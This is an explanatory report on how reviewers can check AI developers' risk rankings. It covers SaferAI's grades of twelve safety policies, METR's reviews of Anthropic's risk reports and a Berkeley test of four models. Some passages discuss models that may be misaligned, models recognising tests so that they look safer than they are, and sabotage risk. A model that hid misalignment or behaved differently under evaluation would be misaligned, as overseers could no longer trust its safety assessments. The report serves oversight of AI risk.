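Changing one number at a time can make a ranking look more stable than it is. Suppose the biological attack kills 5,000 people instead of 50,000, which lowers the loss to $50 billion. At the original probability, R5 still ranks first, with an expected loss of $25 million. If its probability is also lowered to 0.00001, its expected loss is only $500,000, which puts it below the data leak and the discriminatory hiring output, although neither change alone would do so. The reviewer should ask how plausible the combination is, because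 two extreme values together are usually less likely than either one, unless the same mistake could cause both.

Another useful check is to move the category limits. If the company set the border between likelihood ratings 2 and 3 at 25% instead of 10%, the data leak's score would drop from 12 to 8, while the hiring output would stay at 12. The leak has the slightly larger expected loss, so a border chosen for convenience would put the two risks in the wrong order.

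A reviewer should then check whether a change in the ranking would change what the company buys. With a budget of $5 million, R5's first layer of safeguards is a better purchase than misuse monitoring for R4 if R5's probability is above about 1 in 33,000. At 1 in 40,000, R5 is still the larger risk, but the monitoring removes more expected loss. The board has to decide what to buy, so the probability at which the purchase changes is more useful to it than the probability at which the ranking changes.

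### Events that should reopen the register

A yearly review is too slow for a risk that can change with one model release. The register should therefore list the events that require a new assessment, such as a near miss, and the person responsible for noticing each one.

Stelling and colleagues scored 12 companies on how well they specify how often they test their models. Anthropic got 100% for specifying the frequency both by time and by the amount of computing used in training. Naver, a South Korean company, got 90% for testing every three months or whenever performance increases sixfold. Seven companies scored 10% or less. On monitoring changes outside the company, such as attackers becoming more skilled, ten scored 10% or less.

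METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, argues in a June 2026 progress report that periodically assessing a whole company is much more promising for misalignment risks than assessing one model at its public release. This seems right because developers also use unreleased models, which can do harm inside the company.

Naming a trigger doesn't help if nobody notices when it occurs. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post for security specialists, Anthropic found an eleven-month gap in a classifier and then raised its earlier risk rating for known chemical and biological weapons. Suppose the invented company's filter stopped 90% of attacks while it was on, but was off for 11 months of the year. If attacks were spread evenly, the filter would have stopped only 7.5% of them. The reviewer should therefore ask when someone last tested each safeguard that the ratings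 depend on.

### Grades for twelve companies

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI scored each policy on 65 criteria based on practices in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analyzing and evaluating them, treating them, and governance. A policy gets 0% on a criterion it doesn't mention and 100% on one where it meets the highest possible standard. Two researchers did the first scoring, and two others reviewed all the scores for consistency.

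These are the results for five of the companies:

| Company | Overall | Identifying risks | Analyzing and evaluating risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 26% | 21% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 32% | 28% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 22% | 21% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 14% | 11% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% | 5% |
| Median of all 12 | 18% | 16% | 17% |
| Best score on every criterion, combined | 54% | 47% | 39% |

A company that copied its competitors' best practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. It would get only 39% for analyzing and evaluating risks, its lowest score in the four areas. Companies could improve there by copying each other, but some of the elements needed to meet the criteria are missing from every policy. For example, no company expresses its risk tolerance as a combination of severity and probability, and none publishes severity and probability scores for its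 risk models.

One criterion is whether companies prioritize the most severe and probable risks. Scores on this criterion ranged from 0% to 75%, with the highest going to Cohere, even though its overall score was the lowest. In its policy, Cohere describes identifying possible risks and then assessing the likelihood and severity of the harm, and it rates various harms from low to very high. The researchers found no apparent connection between NVIDIA's three-part score and specific scenarios of harm.

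Cohere's policy would still fail the second check because it leaves out radiological and nuclear risks, as well as AI systems that act autonomously or copy themselves. Cohere argues that studies of how likely these are to cause real harm use immature methods and often don't explain clearly how the harm would happen. That may be true of the evidence, but it is a reason to mark these risks "unknown" in the register rather than omit them, because even an orderly ranking procedure misses any catastrophe left off the list.

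The researchers acknowledge that they graded whether a policy contains a commitment, not whether the commitment is good or the company keeps it. A developer with careful internal practices but a short public policy would score badly. They also call their criteria aspirational and say that low scores may be natural in such a young field. They disclose that SaferAI helped write the policy of G42, an Emirati company that came third with 24%. The grades are also becoming outdated. Anthropic's grade is for its May 2025 policy, which it replaced in February 2026.

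### What a "low" rating can rest on

METR has examined the evidence for particular ratings as well as the policies. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, rated the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models, which pursue goals their developers didn't intend, as "low", up from "very low" previously.

Anthropic supports the new rating with eight main claims. The third is that these models are "very unlikely" to have unknown misalignment that is both severe and pervasive. Anthropic bases this claim on four arguments, each of which supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". The arguments concern its experience with earlier models, its experience with training processes deliberately designed to cause problems, how it trained the current models, and its tests of those models.

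Several moderate arguments can add up to a strong one, but only if they don't share a weakness. Suppose a reviewer starts with a 50% probability of misalignment and considers four arguments, each of which alone would lower it to 25%. If the arguments are independent, together they lower it to about 1.2%. If all four depend on the same assumption, they count as one argument and the probability stays at 25%. Anthropic acknowledges as a limitation that models may recognize tests more often than it believes. This is a possible shared weakness, because it could make both the earlier and current models look safer than they are.

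Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's assessment in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because of the models' limited capabilities rather than safeguards or alignment training. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

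These conclusions are compatible. Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 90% chance that a risk is 1 in 100,000 a year and a 10% chance that it is 1 in 100. The most likely value is 1 in 100,000, but the average is about 1 in 1,000, which is 100 times higher. A register that records only "low" leaves out this difference. The reviewer should ask the company both which value it considers most likely and how confident it is that the risk is below its limit.

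The reason for a rating also affects how long it will last. Developers are working hard to make models more capable, so a rating based on limited capability may not hold for the next model. METR had also relied partly on limited capabilities in 2025, when it agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophic sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was low. Both judgments may have been correct, but the later one was about much stronger models, and METR can't keep using this argument indefinitely. A rating based on safeguards would last longer if the company kept testing them and they held up against stronger models.

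METR has disagreed more sharply with another of Anthropic's ratings. Anthropic's February 2026 report called the catastrophic risk from models automating research and development "very low". METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report didn't adequately support this rating, since it relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff. METR (2026) later expected Anthropic to revise the public version, so an outside review can at least improve the written argument.

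### How much a reviewer gets to see

Jurkovic and colleagues describe their October review as "relatively lightweight". They worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's report, which contained material missing from the public one. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither, and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions during Anthropic's checks.

METR had much more non-public data for its next review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A reviewer should therefore check the rating and the threshold separately, because a company can be right about only one of them.

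The reviewer had better access, but the public still couldn't check the result. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came out the same day, but Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said the confidential details could accelerate other AI developers. This concern is reasonable and not only commercial, since faster competitors could also increase the risk. But readers have to trust METR's reading of evidence they can't see, and METR notes that much of it has several plausible interpretations. METR does list which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, and any company that redacts its register could do the same.

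Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" AI companies is premature. Companies don't make standardized safety claims that someone could cleanly confirm or refute, and there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. The six checks are more modest than verification or auditing, because they can show that a ranking doesn't follow from its own estimates, or that an estimate has no support, but not that 1 in 2,000 is the right probability for R5.

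### The Berkeley test on released models

The UC Berkeley researchers tested their profile of the NIST framework before asking developers to use it. *Can We Manage the Risks of General-Purpose AI Systems?* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2023) describes how they applied the profile's minimum steps to four models already on the market (GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2 and Llama 2). They rated how fully the developer had met each step as high, medium or low, or as "unclear" if they found too little information.

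Barrett and colleagues used only public information and judged the models after the fact, whereas a developer would apply the profile while building a model. They therefore present the exercise as an illustration of how the steps apply to real systems. They repeated it on newer models for version 1.1.

The "unclear" rating in Berkeley's scale is a good feature that risk registers could copy, because it distinguishes companies that lack a practice from companies that haven't disclosed whether they have it. SaferAI gives a company 0% for anything its policy doesn't mention, on the grounds that companies should document these practices publicly. That is defensible for grading public commitments, but it gives both kinds of company the same score.

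For prioritization, a larger gap in the 2023 test is that it covered only the nine minimum steps, which do not include ranking risks. A developer could have earned a high rating on all nine and still ranked its largest risk last.

### Whether better rankings lead to better decisions

None of these reviews tested whether any prioritization method leads companies to make better decisions. SaferAI graded commitments, METR examined evidence and arguments, and the Berkeley researchers looked for signs that developers had followed certain steps. Stelling and colleagues say that raising the median score to the best available could make AI substantially safer, but only if better policies correlate with lower risk. Ziosi and colleagues find that developers of the most advanced AI still make limited use of established risk management techniques, so there are also few cases to learn from.

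Researchers could test part of this fairly cheaply. They could give teams the same invented risk register and budget, and randomly assign each team a matrix, a logarithmic scale or a table of expected losses. Because the researchers would set the true probabilities, they could calculate how much expected loss each team removes. This would show which method helps people choose well from good estimates. Researchers could test the estimates themselves by scoring companies' forecasts of more frequent events, such as how often users get past a filter, though skill at those forecasts may not carry over to catastrophes.

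It would be harder to test whether a company follows its ranking even when that is expensive. A reviewer can get some evidence by comparing last year's register with what the company then funded, delayed or canceled. If R5 ranked first but received no money, the reviewer should ask who decided not to fund it and whether they wrote down why.
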